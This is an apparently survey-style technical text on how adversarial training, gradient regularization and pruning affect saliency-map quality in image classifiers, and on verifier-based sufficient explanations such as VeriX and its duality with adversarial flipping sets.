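Bhusal and colleagues measured the sparsity, stability and faithfulness of explanations on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. They trained networks ordinarily, adversarially, and adversarially with a smoothing block, then averaged the explanation scores over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The table gives the scores for plain gradient maps. AOPC, the average drop as the most important pixels are removed, comes from the ROAD test.

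| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Relative output stability (lower is better) | ROAD AOPC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
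| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

On every dataset, adversarial training made the gradient maps sparser but worsened their relative output stability. Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern, with smaller gains in sparsity. On CIFAR-10, its Gini index rose from 0.61 to 0.71 and its stability score worsened from 4.25 to 4.48. Adding Gaussian noise to the images, however, changed the maps of adversarially trained networks less than those of ordinary ones.

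Faithfulness hardly changed for gradient maps. For Integrated Gradients, the ROAD score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but fell slightly on the clothing images. These gains may partly come from a change in how the networks respond to filled-in pixels.

The ImageNette results are weak evidence about robust networks because the adversarially trained network was hardly robust. It lost 25 points of clean accuracy and reached only 12.2% accuracy under an attack limited to a single brightness step, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Its Gini index also barely rose.

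The smoothing block takes the feature maps A of an early layer, blurs each one with a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the originals:

```
SmoothBlock(A) = A + Mix( Blur(A) )
```

Placing the block after the first group of layers worked slightly better than placing it later. Other filters gave uneven results, so smoothing does not dependably improve output stability. A median filter improved the stability score of gradient maps over ordinary training, lowering it to 10.01 on clothing and 2.55 on ImageNette. But it worsened the score for Integrated Gradients on clothing from 9.19 to 11.94.

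In a study, 65 graduate students with at least a year of computer vision experience rated gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not know which network had produced each map.

| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map is sufficient to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
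| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharp but incomplete. The two adversarial versions differ in trust by only 0.06, although the study reports the difference as statistically significant. The ratings are good evidence that people prefer these maps, but they don't show that people understood the networks better, because nobody asked the participants to predict a network's output or find a fault in it.

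### Whether the stability measure penalizes robust networks

Relative output stability divides the relative change in the explanation map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is designed to make the change in the logits small, so a robust network gets a worse score than an ordinary network even when their maps are equally stable.

The score even depends on the scale of the logits, which has nothing to do with the explanation. Suppose someone multiplies every logit by a constant c. The gradient φ is multiplied by c as well, so

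```
relative change in the map:   (c·φ − c·φ′) / (c·φ)  =  (φ − φ′) / φ
change in the logits:         c · ‖z − z′‖
stability score:              old score / c
```

Halving all the logits doubles the score, as long as the change in the logits stays above the small constant in the definition, but leaves the predicted classes and the appearance of the maps unchanged. Robust networks tend to be less confident, which often means smaller differences between logits, so the comparison probably includes some of this effect.

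On CIFAR-10 the score rose by about 9%. If the robust network's logits moved about 9% less than the ordinary network's, that alone would explain the rise. The difference in logit movement may well be much larger, in which case the robust network's map was steadier. Bhusal and colleagues don't report the changes in the maps and logits separately. The measure's bias against sparse maps may also have raised the robust network's score.

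The score measures how much the map changes relative to the output, so a worse value doesn't mean that a user will see the map change more. This is a reasonable measure if an explanation should change only as much as the output does, in which case a network with a very steady output ought to have a very steady map. But dividing by the change in the input would be a fairer way to compare networks.

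A deliberate attack on the map avoids the division. Levine and colleagues tested such an attack on MNIST and found that adversarial training hardly protected the maps. Their test is therefore better evidence that robust predictions don't guarantee robust maps, though it concerns one small network. The attack was also large, with a Euclidean length of 10, whereas Noack and colleagues used budgets of 1.5 and 2.5 for adversarial training on the same digits. Adversarial training may protect maps better against changes of the size used in training.

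### Whether gradients mark the features that matter

All these comparisons take for granted that a large gradient marks an important pixel. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption directly. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, made one dataset that kept only the highest-ranked k% and another that kept only the lowest-ranked k%, and trained a new network on each. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

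```
DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels
              − accuracy with only the bottom k% of pixels
```

A positive value means the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average. The experiments used four image datasets, and each result was averaged over five runs. For ordinary fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, the value was positive at every k below 100%. Across the other datasets, robust networks consistently satisfied the assumption, while ordinary networks could violate it badly.

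Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests a new network rather than the one being explained. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset where it is known which part of each image determines the class. Each image has a handwritten digit, which determines the class, above or below a square with two diagonals, which is the same for every class. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the square, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

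Their explanation is feature leakage, meaning that the gradient also highlights places where other images in the dataset have their informative features. A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose an input has ten positions, one of which holds a signal of 1 or −1 that gives the class, while the other nine hold 0. The score

```
S(x) = x1 + x2 + … + x10
```

classifies every input correctly, wherever the signal is. But its gradient is 1 at all ten positions, so the map highlights the nine empty ones as strongly as the signal. This classifier is also fragile, since changing every position by slightly more than 0.1 reverses the sign of the score.

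A more robust classifier could ignore values between −0.5 and 0.5 and move the rest 0.5 closer to zero before adding them. It withstands any change of less than 0.5 per position. Its gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else, so in this example the requirement that makes the classifier robust also removes the leakage. Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in ordinary networks with one very wide hidden layer on a simplified version of BlockMNIST.

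One reply is that the leaking gradient is correct, because it shows which small changes would alter the score, and putting part of a digit in the empty block would alter it. On this view, the mistake is reading a gradient map as a picture of where the evidence is. This defends the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but many people use saliency maps to find the evidence.

Yona and Greenfeld found accurate gradient maps for ordinary networks, but in their pairs of photographs, the one that determined the label always came first. Leakage requires the informative part to move from image to image, as objects in real photographs do, so their finding does not contradict these results.

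The off-manifold argument of Srinivas and colleagues gives another reason why robust networks differ. No BlockMNIST image contains two digits, so adding strokes to the empty block moves the image away from the data. A network insensitive to such changes has little gradient in that block. Leakage is therefore a problem for gradient maps of ordinary networks, and BlockMNIST is the clearest evidence that adversarial training can make a gradient map more accurate as well as more attractive.

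### Penalizing large gradients

The reverse claim is that training a network to have better explanations makes it robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

```
L(θ, x, y)  +  λ · ‖∇x L(θ, x, y)‖²
```

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a thesis that includes this work, gives the underlying hypothesis that smooth gradients with fewer extreme values should be easier to interpret and harder to exploit. The penalized networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. Adversarial examples made to fool the penalized networks caused mistakes that people rated as more reasonable.

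Examples made for another network are a weak test, because the attacker hasn't used the gradients of the network being attacked. Noack and colleagues report that the penalty also worked against the one-step attack and two other early attacks, but none of these is as strong as PGD with many steps.

We also can't conclude from the penalty that interpretability causes robustness. By the dual-norm argument, the largest increase in loss that a small Euclidean attack can cause is proportional to the length of the loss gradient, so penalizing that length is an approximate form of robust training. The penalty would help against small attacks even if the resulting map looked like noise.

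### Copying the maps of a robust network

Noack and colleagues tried to separate the direction of the gradient from its size. They first trained a robust network and computed a SmoothGrad map for every training image, setting scores within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero. They then trained a new network on ordinary images with the loss

```
classification loss  −  λ_d · cos(g, target map)  +  λ_m · ‖g‖
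```

where g is the gradient of the correct class's logit. The cosine is 1 when g points in the same direction as the target map. For comparison, other networks had a penalty on the size of all the logits' gradients and no target map, or target maps whose pixels the team had shuffled, or target maps from an ordinary network.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The two groups of rows differ in clean accuracy because the team matched one group to a stronger adversarially trained network and the other to a weaker one.

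| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 80/255 | ℓ2, 320/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 320/255 | 76.04% | 67.57% | 58.29% | 38.40% |
| Gradient size penalty | 78.93% | 61.41% | 8.35% | 11.23% |
| Robust network's gradient maps | 78.68% | 63.74% | 12.56% | 16.28% |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad maps | 78.97% | 62.64% | 12.42% | 18.78% |
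| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 80/255 | 90.34% | 75.14% | 20.44% | 25.37% |
| Gradient size penalty | 85.41% | 58.96% | 3.32% | 2.51% |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad maps | 85.69% | 63.71% | 7.98% | 14.25% |
| The same maps, shuffled | 85.70% | 58.20% | 1.91% | 1.87% |
| Ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps | 84.39% | 53.84% | 0.56% | 1.84% |

Training a network to match a robust network's maps gave more robustness than penalizing gradient size. On MNIST, shuffling a larger share of the target pixels made the network less robust even though its gradients got smaller, so gradient size can't explain the difference, and gradient direction has its own effect.

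But that effect is small compared with that of adversarial training. Under the largest Euclidean attack, the best map-trained network reached 12.56% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 58.29%. On MNIST, map training was slightly ahead at the largest ℓ∞ budget, 11.52% against 10.94%, but both networks had almost failed. These figures are averages over three random restarts of one type of attack, so worst-case accuracy is probably lower.

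The target maps also came from a robust network, so they could carry over some of its robustness whether or not people find them readable. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps, which are easier to read, often worked better than plain gradients from the same network. That supports their view in the attacks where it happened. But SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network protected the new network no better than shuffled maps, even though they sometimes picked out a bird's head or an aeroplane's tail. Noack and colleagues don't offer the method as a practical defence, since it needs a network that is already robust.

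### Keeping the explanation constant under attack

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) instead trains models to keep their explanations consistent when an attacker changes the image. Whether this can work depends on the type of explanation. A constant gradient map does not guarantee robustness, since even an easily fooled linear model has one.

For a complete attribution method such as Integrated Gradients, with scores φ_i, there is a guarantee. If the baseline stays the same, then for any change r,

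```
| f(x + r) − f(x) |  =  | Σ_i [ φ_i(x + r) − φ_i(x) ] |
                     ≤  Σ_i | φ_i(x + r) − φ_i(x) |
```

If no permitted change to the input can alter the attribution scores by more than a certain total, none can alter the output by more than that total. Applying this limit to the difference between two class scores can show that the prediction won't change. Robustness then follows from the stability of the attribution scores and has little to do with whether people can read the map.

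Training a network to give stable explanations involves searching for the input change that disturbs the explanation most, much as adversarial training involves searching for the one that raises the loss most. Good results would therefore show that another form of adversarial training works, not that clear explanations are a defence by themselves.

### Aligned gradients without a robust network

The most direct test of the reverse claim uses neither attacked images nor a robust network. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers with the loss

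```
classification loss  +  λ · Σ_c [ 1 − cos( ∇S_c(x), g(x, c) ) ]
```

where the target g(x, c) is a direction in which the image x should come to look more like class c. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so this is not a size penalty. They tried four kinds of target. Three point from x towards an example of the class: one fixed training image, the average of the class's images, or the nearest image of that class. The fourth comes from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise.

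Ganz and colleagues checked the result by making large targeted changes to test images and looking at whether features of the target class appeared. They report robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, and better results than adversarial training with few training images and for vision transformers trained from scratch.

This result is much stronger than Noack and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that Noack's method aligned only the correct class's gradient, while this one aligns the gradients of all classes. An attack succeeds by changing the difference between two class scores, so it can still exploit the other classes' gradients if they are not aligned.

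Human-like gradients may still not be what makes these networks robust. Take the targets that point to the average image m_c of each class. A score whose gradient is exactly m_c − x is

```
S_c(x) = −½ · ‖x − m_c‖²  +  constant
```

which rises as the image gets closer to the class average. Perfect alignment would therefore make each score depend only on the distance to that average. Such scores change smoothly and are hard to shift with small changes, although they classify photographs poorly. The nearest-image targets similarly push the network towards comparing distances to training images. Both kinds of target teach the network about Euclidean distances between classes, which is what robustness to Euclidean attacks depends on. The diffusion model brings in information about disturbed images too, since it learned from noisy ones.

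Strong attacks are especially important for testing defences that train gradients, because the penalty applies at the training images and a network can satisfy it there while its score drops steeply a short distance away. An attack that follows the gradient from the original image might then miss a nearby failure. Random restarts, attacks that don't use gradients, and attacks designed for the particular defence help find such failures. A claim that a defence matches adversarial training should be tested with these attacks as well as PGD.

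Ganz and colleagues also added their gradient-alignment term to ordinary adversarial training and to TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and reported that robustness improved by up to 5.25%.

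## Explanations guaranteed by robustness verification

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that no change within a stated range alters a network's prediction, or to find a change that does. It can sometimes prove that a network is robust, which a failed attack can't do. Some researchers use verifiers to explain predictions by checking which features have to stay fixed for the proof to succeed.

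### Sufficient explanations

A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction at x if the prediction stays the same whatever the other features do within a range ε:

```
for every x′ with   x′_i = x_i          for each i in S
             and    |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε    for every other i,
the network predicts the same class for x′ as for x
```

The set of all features is always sufficient, so only small sets are informative. A sufficient explanation is a sufficient set that is minimal, so dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. A minimal set isn't always the smallest, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues explain in *FAME* (2026). For the function "x1 or (x2 and x3)" at (1,1,1), the set {2,3} is minimal, but {1} is also sufficient and is smaller. A sufficient set with the fewest features is called a minimum explanation.

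Checking whether S is sufficient is a robustness verification query in which the attacker may change only the features outside S. If S is empty, this is the ordinary query of whether the network is robust at x.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) gives a small example. The input is (0,1,1), and features 2 and 3 are fixed while feature 1 may take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 then has a value between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the network gives the predicted class a score between 46 and 55 and the other class a score between 15 and 22. These ranges don't overlap, so fixing features 2 and 3 is sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

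Older methods such as Anchors and SIS look for sufficient sets by sampling, which can miss rare failures. Bassan and colleagues checked explanations from both methods for 100 images per dataset. Those from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of MNIST digits, 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 17% of traffic signs, while those from SIS were sufficient for 22%, 0% and 6%. This test is stricter than the goal Anchors was designed for, which is to find a set that preserves the prediction with high probability.

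### The duality with changes that flip the output

A set of features is a flipping set if some permitted change to those features alone alters the prediction. For the function "x1 and (x2 or x3)" at (1,1,1), where each feature may be 0 or 1, the minimal flipping sets are {1} and {2,3}. The sufficient explanations are {1,2} and {1,3}.

Each sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every flipping set. A set with this property is called a hitting set. The sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and the reverse also holds. The argument is short:

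```
S is sufficient      ⇔  no flipping set lies entirely outside S
                     ⇔  S shares a feature with every flipping set

T is a flipping set  ⇔  the features outside T are not sufficient
                     ⇔  T shares a feature with every sufficient set
```

Two theorems are known as the duality between explanations and counterexamples. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, proved the first in 2019. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this theorem concerns rules that hold for all inputs. In one example, "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" guarantees an output of 1, while "x1 = 0" and "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0" each guarantee an output of 0. Every minimal rule for one output contradicts every minimal rule for the other.

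The theorem about a single input, worked through above, dates from 2020. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) credits it to Ignatiev and colleagues and traces the idea to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved the version that limits changes to a distance ε. In this version, a flipping set consists of the features changed in some adversarial example within that distance. If no such example exists, there are no flipping sets, and the only sufficient explanation is the empty set.

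### Dropping features one at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute a sufficient explanation with a deletion algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free the next feature, keep all earlier freed features free, and ask the verifier whether the prediction can change.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again and keep the verifier's counterexample.
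4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

For the function "x1 and (x2 or x3)" at the input (1,1,1), the algorithm can't free x1 because the output could change. It can free x2 because x3 is still 1. It then can't free x3, because x2 and x3 could both be 0. The resulting explanation is {1,3}, but trying x3 before x2 would give {1,2}. One pass is enough because freeing more features only gives an attacker more options, so a feature that couldn't be freed earlier can't be freed later.

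The order in which VeriX tries the pixels also affects the size of the explanation. VeriX scores each pixel's influence by a form of occlusion, deleting or inverting one pixel at a time, and then tries the least influential pixels first. On MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

The algorithm calls the verifier once per feature. When pixels could vary within a range of 3% of full brightness, VeriX took 161 seconds per MNIST image for a small fully connected network and 4,957 seconds for a convolutional one. For a convolutional network that classified traffic signs, it took 12,935 seconds, or about 3.6 hours.

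*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, VeriX+, which tries to free half of the remaining pixels with one call and splits the group only if that fails. The method needs only two calls if every pixel can be freed, but more than one call per pixel if none can. On a convolutional MNIST network, testing pixels in groups and checking rival classes in a better order cut the time from 439 to 46 seconds without changing the explanations. Ordering the pixels by how far a change within the range could lower the class score also made explanations smaller. For traffic signs, they shrank from 569 to 356 of 1,024 pixels.

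### How hard the problem is

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but all known exact methods for deciding whether one exists can take time exponential in the size of the network. Finding a minimal explanation requires up to one such decision per feature.

A minimum explanation is harder to find, because there can be exponentially many minimal explanations to compare. Another method, based on the duality, is to collect flipping sets and look for their smallest hitting set. This problem is also NP-hard, but Bassan, Amir and colleagues note in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) that existing optimization software can often solve it in practice.

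*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to text without listing every flipping set in advance. In the three-feature example, the procedure starts with no features fixed, and the verifier finds that changing x1 flips the output. The smallest set that hits {1} is {1}, so the procedure fixes x1 next. The verifier then finds a counterexample that changes x2 and x3. The smallest sets that hit both {1} and {2,3} have two features, such as {1,2}, and the verifier confirms that {1,2} is sufficient. No smaller set is sufficient, because it would miss one of the flipping sets already found. Counterexamples that change few features are the most useful because there are fewer ways to hit them.

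### Faster proofs on a reduced network

Verification takes less time on a smaller network, but a proof about the smaller network has to apply to the original. Bassan and colleagues ensure this by replacing groups of neurons that behave similarly with the range of their outputs. The reduced network therefore gives a range for each class score that always contains the original score. If the predicted class still has the highest score in the worst case, the set is sufficient for the original network too.

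The reverse doesn't hold, because the ranges discard connections between neurons. Suppose the predicted class leads its rival by

```
lead = h1 − h2 + 0.1·h3 + 0.5
```

where h1 and h2 are always equal and all three neurons have values between 0 and 1. The true lead is at least 0.5. Replacing all three neurons with the range from 0 to 1 gives a lead between −0.5 and 1.6, so the proof fails. Restoring h1 and h2 while leaving h3 as a range gives 0.5 to 0.6, and the proof succeeds with one neuron fewer than the original.

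The full method starts with 10% of the neurons and runs the deletion algorithm. When a proof fails, it tests the counterexample on the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the method restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again. Given enough time, it reaches the same explanation as deletion on the full network.

The table compares the two methods, with pixels as features. The last two columns give the average explanation size when the researchers stopped both at a time limit.

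| Dataset and range (full brightness = 1) | Time, full network | Time, reduced networks | Time limit | Size, full network | Size, reduced networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| Traffic signs, 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

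Reducing the network by a fixed amount worked less well. Within the MNIST time limit, keeping 10% of the neurons gave explanations of 507 pixels because too many proofs failed, while keeping 90% gave explanations of 373 pixels because each proof took too long. The best fixed level, 50%, gave explanations of 286 pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues keep the network but simplify its behaviour. They calculate a linear lower bound on the predicted class's lead, which limits how much each pixel can reduce it. If the lead is 10 and four pixels can reduce it by at most 2, 3, 4 and 7, the method can free the first three together because they reduce it by at most 9. Testing pixels separately wouldn't justify this, because pixels that can be freed alone can't always be freed together. In "x1 and (x2 or x3)", for example, either x2 or x3 can be freed, but not both. On a small residual network for CIFAR-10,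 one round freed an average of 5.5 of 1,024 pixels, while repeatedly recalculating the bounds freed 476. The exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. The explanations from Boumazouza and colleagues' method are sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

### Training a network to output its explanation

A network can also learn to produce short sufficient sets itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network with two outputs, the prediction and a score for each input feature. The explanation consists of the features whose score exceeds a threshold. The loss has three parts:

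- The prediction loss penalises wrong labels.
- The faithfulness loss penalises explanations that don't preserve the prediction when the other features change.
- The cardinality loss penalises large explanations. Without it, the network could satisfy the faithfulness loss by selecting nearly everything.

This removes the search, since one pass through the network gives both the prediction and the explanation. Training encourages sufficiency but doesn't prove it, so a user who needs a guarantee could check the set with one verifier query instead of one per feature.

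### Whether robust networks have smaller explanations

Wu, Li and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained MNIST network, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons. For correctly classified digits and a range of 5% of full brightness, explanations averaged 177 pixels for the ordinary network and 128 for the adversarially trained one. On images altered to fool a different network, explanations of correct predictions averaged 466 pixels for the ordinary network and 299 for the adversarially trained one.

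These averages leave out images whose explanation is empty because the network was already robust with no pixels fixed. Such images made up 4% of the correctly classified digits for the ordinary network and 52.3% for the robust one. Counting their explanations as size zero gives averages of about 170 pixels for the ordinary network and about 61 for the robust one, so the published figures understate the difference.

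The researchers suggest that the robust network learned to rely on fewer, indispensable pixels, but a network that used the same pixels as before and tolerated larger changes to each would also get smaller explanations. By the duality, a network with fewer flipping sets can have smaller explanations, and adversarial training is designed to remove flipping sets. Comparing the networks at different ranges, each chosen so that the same share of images is already robust, would better test whether the robust network relies on fewer pixels.

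Both networks had larger explanations for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Explanations were also larger when a digit classifier received photographs or images of traffic signs, and explanation size identified these unfamiliar inputs better than the classifier's confidence did.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The experiments cover small images and mostly small networks. The images have at most 1,458 pixels, while a standard ImageNet picture has 50,176, and the deletion algorithm would have to test each one. With a verifier that uses bounds and is sometimes inconclusive, VeriX took about 2.4 hours per image on a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs. Pixels with inconclusive results stay in the explanation, which increased the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels on a small MNIST network.

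The user chooses the range ε, and pixels outside the explanation are irrelevant only to changes within that range. This choice can determine the whole result. For one handwritten 0, a range of 1% made every pixel irrelevant, and larger ranges left more and more pixels in the explanation. With a small range, the explanation may also omit pixels the network relies on. In the horse example, this could happen to the watermark if no change within the range can erase it.

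A range that covers every possible value avoids this problem, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines explanations this way. But the guarantee then has to cover inputs that never occur. Suppose a model computes "x1 and x2", and the two features are always equal in the data. At (1,1), fixing x1 determines the output for every real input, but the explanation must include both features because the verifier also checks (1,0). For photographs, most of the permitted inputs would be meaningless patterns of pixels, and nobody has an exact description of realistic photographs that could exclude them. For text, La Malfa and colleagues can limit each word to a list of its closest neighbours, although a sentence with several replaced words may still be unnatural.

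A guaranteed explanation can also be hard to read. The improved VeriX+ explanations for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network still contained 554 of 1,024 pixels on average, and one image can have many different minimal explanations. MNIST explanations include scattered background pixels because a white stroke there could turn the digit into another one. This is correct information about the network, and each pixel comes with a counterexample that helps show why it is included, but hundreds of pixels and counterexamples are more than most people can use.

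## How pruning and quantization affect explanations, and how attributions guide compression

The reduced networks that speed up verification come with a proof that covers the original network, whereas ordinary pruned and quantized networks do not. Engineers usually check that accuracy has not dropped, but a compressed network can give the same labels for different reasons.

Pruning could make explanations clearer. Suppose a class score is x1 plus 0.05 times each of twenty other features, so its gradient has one large entry and twenty small ones. If the small terms rarely change the predicted label, pruning their weights hardly affects accuracy and leaves x1 as the only feature with a nonzero gradient.

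Pruning could also make explanations less clear by forcing features to share units. Suppose a network recognises parachutes with one unit for canopies and another for blue sky, and adds their outputs, giving ReLU(canopy) + ReLU(sky). A smaller network could use one unit, ReLU(canopy + sky). Since the canopy and sky values are never negative, the two networks give equal scores and gradients. But the pictures that activate the single unit will be a mixture of canopies and sky. A concept-based explanation can therefore get worse while the saliency map stays the same.

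### Pruned image classifiers

Suwal and colleagues looked for both effects in a ResNet-18 trained on the ten-class ImageNette. Their procedure comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. They trained the network, removed the smallest weights across all layers, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained again. They repeated this until they had removed 70% of the weights.

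| Weights removed | Accuracy | Plain gradient maps | Integrated Gradients maps | CRAFT concepts for "parachute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% | Baseline | Baseline | Distinct, mostly bright canopies against clear sky |
| 10% | 83.1% | Sparsest | Faithfulness about the same | Distinct |
| 20% | 84.3% | Most faithful | Sparsest, faithfulness about the same | Distinct, with less variety in the surroundings |
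| 30% | 85.6% | More faithful than baseline | Faithfulness about to improve | Canopies start to mix with water and folds of fabric |
| 50% | 85.0% | More faithful than baseline, background noise returns | Among the most faithful, but noisier to look at | More mixing |
| 70% | 84.0% | As at 50% | As at 50% | One parachute concept, most others mixed or irrelevant |

Integrated Gradients had its best faithfulness, measured here by the ROAD score, at the pruning levels where the maps looked noisier and the concepts had merged. One possible reason is that pruning may change how a network responds to filled-in pixels, the weakness of this comparison mentioned earlier.

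The concept results are suggestive at most, because they concern one class and the researchers judged coherence by looking at the crops. CRAFT's factorization can also produce different concepts for two networks that differ only in their training run. The study covers only one architecture and one small dataset. Accuracy falls, rises and falls again as pruning increases, so differences of a point or two are probably due to chance.

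In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pruned, adversarially trained and ordinary networks on American and German traffic signs. They pruned lightly, removing about 20% of the weights or 10% of the filters and neurons. They pruned some networks before training and others afterwards, with or without further training.

Suwal, Garg and colleagues conclude that pruning makes saliency maps significantly better, but their sparsity measurements don't support this. In the VGG-16 networks, pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01 for any of three attribution methods. Pruning before training never raised the index and lowered it by up to 0.25. They acknowledge this but say the pruned networks' maps follow the outlines of the figures on the signs more clearly. The Gini index wouldn't detect such a change, but a few example maps are weak evidence for it.

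Adversarial training didn't make the maps of the American signs sparser either. It lowered their Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05, and it raised the index for the German signs by only 0.01 to 0.03. The paper suggests that the images are too small for the usual effect. But CIFAR-10 images are also small, and adversarial training made their maps much sparser in Bhusal and colleagues' study.

In the ROAD test on American signs, accuracy fell faster for nearly all the pruned VGG-16 networks than for the ordinary and adversarially trained ones. On German signs, results for the pruned and ordinary networks overlapped, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell most slowly. One would expect a network trained to ignore small pixel changes to lose accuracy slowly, whatever the quality of its attribution maps.

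### Why earlier studies disagree

The earliest careful measurement, by Frankle and Bau (2019) in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, found that pruning had almost no effect. They pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time, then resetting the rest to their values from early in training and retraining. They then used Network Dissection to count how many of the 2,048 units in the last group of layers matched a labelled concept.

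With 16.8% of the weights left, both accuracy and the number of matching units were about the same as in the full network. Both declined with further pruning. Concepts such as objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones. The results were similar for three networks with different random initializations.

The count stayed steady, but some units lost or changed their concept. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same one. So only about 56% of the original detectors kept their concept. Retraining may account for some of these changes.

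Frankle and Bau's result can be consistent with concepts blurring at 30% pruning, because the two studies measured different things. Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept even if the unit also responds to something else. CRAFT finds directions that may involve many units, and a person then judges whether each one makes sense. Pruning could therefore leave the number of concept detectors unchanged while making the network's representation of parachutes more mixed. If the results did conflict, the automatic count over three large networks would be better evidence than an inspection of one class.

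Frankle and Bau also warn that their pruning left every unit in place, so removing whole filters might have other effects. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017) describes a method that removes visually redundant filters. The smaller network is easier to interpret because people have fewer units to inspect, although the remaining units are no clearer than before.

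Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that moderate pruning made the Grad-CAM maps of a VGG-16 less noisy and that heavy pruning made them worse. Suwal and colleagues object that the comparison lacked quantitative rigour. A later review of this work, in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026), reports the same pattern of moderate gains and later losses in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*

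Tan (2024) got a much worse result by removing the least important neurons without retraining. According to Suwal, Garg and colleagues, the predictions stayed the same but the explanations could collapse. This can happen if, for example, a group of neurons adds the same amount h(x) to every class score. The softmax probabilities don't depend on h, so removing these neurons changes no prediction. But the saliency map of a single class score includes the gradient of h, so the map changes completely if that gradient is large. A map of the difference between two class scores would stay the same. It is unknown whether Tan's networks contained such neurons, but the example shows that a map can collapse even when the network still makes its decisions in the same way.

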